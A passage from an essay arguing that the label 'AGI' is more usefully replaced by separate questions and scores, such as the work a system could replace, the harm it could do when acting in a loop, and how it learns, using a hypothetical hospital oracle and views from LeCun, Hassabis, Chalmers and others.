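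LeCun's dispute over general intelligence becomes much smaller if the label is split up or dropped. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, told LeCun he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that the brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis had already accepted that any finite system must specialize to some extent. LeCun thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. A commenter in the forum thread *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that he expects them to surpass people in every domain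 where people are intelligent, which is what most people mean by AGI.

One disagreement may remain, about whether a single system can match the best specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that an AI that both works out protein structures and folds laundry will do each task worse than a specialist, unless it has specialized parts. But that exception narrows the prediction considerably. If the hospital's oracle passed heart questions to one program and drug questions to another without the doctors knowing, they would still have one system that answered everything.

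Chalmers suggests giving each meaning of a disputed word its own label. AGI₁ could be a system that answers any question as well as an expert, and AGI₂ a system that also acts unprompted over many steps. An expert oracle is then AGI₁ but not AGI₂. Once people agree on that, he sees nothing important left to settle about whether the oracle is *really* AGI, except how a community uses the word. That can still matter when a law or contract contains the word, or when the word itself affects how people feel, as "torture" does.

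An important limit of the method is that some ideas, perhaps including moral goodness, may be so basic that no other words can express them. Two people who can't state their dispute without the word "good" may still disagree about more than a word.

### Four questions about the oracle

If the term "AGI" were banned, people who disagree about the hospital oracle could ask what work it could replace, what harm it could do unprompted, whether it could learn a new job, and whether it has interests of its own.

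| Question | Oracle alone | Oracle in a loop | Does agency change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What work could it replace? | Much of the advice specialists give | Also ordering tests and chasing results | Yes |
| What harm could it do unprompted? | None by acting | Wrong orders, all night if nobody checks | Yes, more than for any other question |
| Could it learn a new job? | Only if someone retrains it | To some extent, from its log | Somewhat, but memory matters more |
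| Does it have interests of its own? | No clear sign of any | No clear sign of any | Perhaps, if it set its own goals |

The first three questions have factual answers, though the answer about work varies by hospital. If the law requires a doctor to approve every order, the loop will save fewer hours than it would elsewhere. Managers could estimate the hours saved by comparing two similar wards.

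Narayanan and Kapoor draw a distinction that is useful for assessing harm, between capability (how well a system solves problems) and power (how far it can change its surroundings). The loop adds power without adding medical knowledge. Testers could run the system with the loop for a thousand nights in a simulated ward and count the dangerous orders. The oracle alone would issue none, although it can still give a bad answer or help a poisoner. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that people can choose how much power to give AI. Gwern's argument about competition is a reason to doubt that they will keep limiting it.

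To test learning, the hospital could buy a newly invented scanner. If staff attached the manual to every question, the oracle might give excellent advice about the scanner on the first day, but its advice would be no better after a year. Retraining the oracle or giving it a log of earlier scans would help it improve, and neither requires it to act.

The question about interests is the hardest, and it requires the same method. Without the word "interests", one person may be asking whether the oracle does anything to keep itself going, which it doesn't. Another may be asking whether anything feels good or bad to it. There may be a fact about that, but there is no agreed way to discover it. A third may be asking whether people ought to care what happens to it, which is a moral question. The loop gives the system a lasting goal, but the goal is the doctor's. If the system set its own goals, that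 would matter to someone who thinks having interests just means having goals, and much less to someone who thinks it requires feelings.

Splitting the question also changes who has to decide. The hospital can measure the savings, and a safety regulator can set a limit on dangerous orders. Neither has to wait for the other, or for a panel to decide whether the oracle is AGI.

### Scores, effects and new names

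An alternative to a yes-or-no label is to publish separate scores for capability, generality and autonomy, much as Morris and colleagues do. Putting the oracle in a loop would mainly raise its autonomy score, and a buyer would learn much more from that change than from an argument about whether the product had become AGI.

But "generality" needs splitting too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings researchers have given it, including how many tasks a system can do, whether it can be trained for any task, and whether it can handle material unlike its training data. The oracle might score well on the number of tasks it can do but badly on learning a new one. The division has no natural stopping point, so the right number of scores depends on the decision they will be used to make.

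Another possibility is to set thresholds for particular effects and agree beforehand what will happen when a system reaches them. The hospital could require a nightly review once more than 1 per cent of drug orders reached patients without a doctor's approval. Anyone with access to the records could check the percentage. But such a threshold is crossed only after the effects have occurred, which is tolerable for lost working hours but not for deaths. A threshold for what a system does in a simulation gives earlier warning, but only if the simulation is realistic, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that testers can reproduce the complications of real work. Both kinds of threshold are therefore needed for serious risks.

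LeCun would rather replace the label "AGI". At Meta he used "Advanced Machine Intelligence", as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records. Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure such a system by how fast it learns.

Learning speed is worth measuring, and doing so would immediately show that the oracle fails to learn on the job. But as a replacement for AGI, the new term has many of the same faults. Somebody still has to choose the tasks on which to measure speed, and the paper leaves "useful" undefined. The term also sets a higher bar than most definitions of AGI, since matching people would not be enough.

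### Reasons to keep the word

The simplest argument for keeping the term "AGI" is that companies say they are trying to build it. Even a historian who thought the goal was confused could hardly explain what OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing in 2026 without using the word. Forecasts also use it. In January 2026 Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. Later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he thought AGI possible within five years. Readers who want to know what he expects will learn more by asking what he means by the word than by refusing to discuss it.

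However, this defense is a better reason to report other people's use of the word than to rely on it. According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, Sam Altman, who runs the company most associated with AGI, has called it "not a super-useful term". A forecast of when AGI will arrive also loses much of its value if the term's meaning changes before that date. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but he now thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

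Defenders of the label can also say that a vague word may still have clear cases. Nobody knows exactly what height makes a man tall, but a man of 210 centimeters is tall and a man of 150 isn't. A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, and a machine that could learn and do everything people can, with a body and goals of its own, would be AGI by almost anyone's standard. Gopnik would still reject the term, though, and Calderonio would deny that software could have such goals.

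That is enough for ordinary conversation. But tallness varies along one scale, so people who disagree about where it begins can still agree on which of two men is taller. AGI is more like physical fitness, which includes strength, speed and endurance. An Olympic rower is clearly fit and someone who can't climb the stairs isn't, but it is much harder to say whether a champion weightlifter who gets out of breath on a short run is fitter than an average jogger. A coach choosing a team would do better to ask what the event is. The oracle is like the weightlifter, with enormous knowledge and almost no ability to act unprompted, so the label AGI is least useful for the kind of system in dispute.
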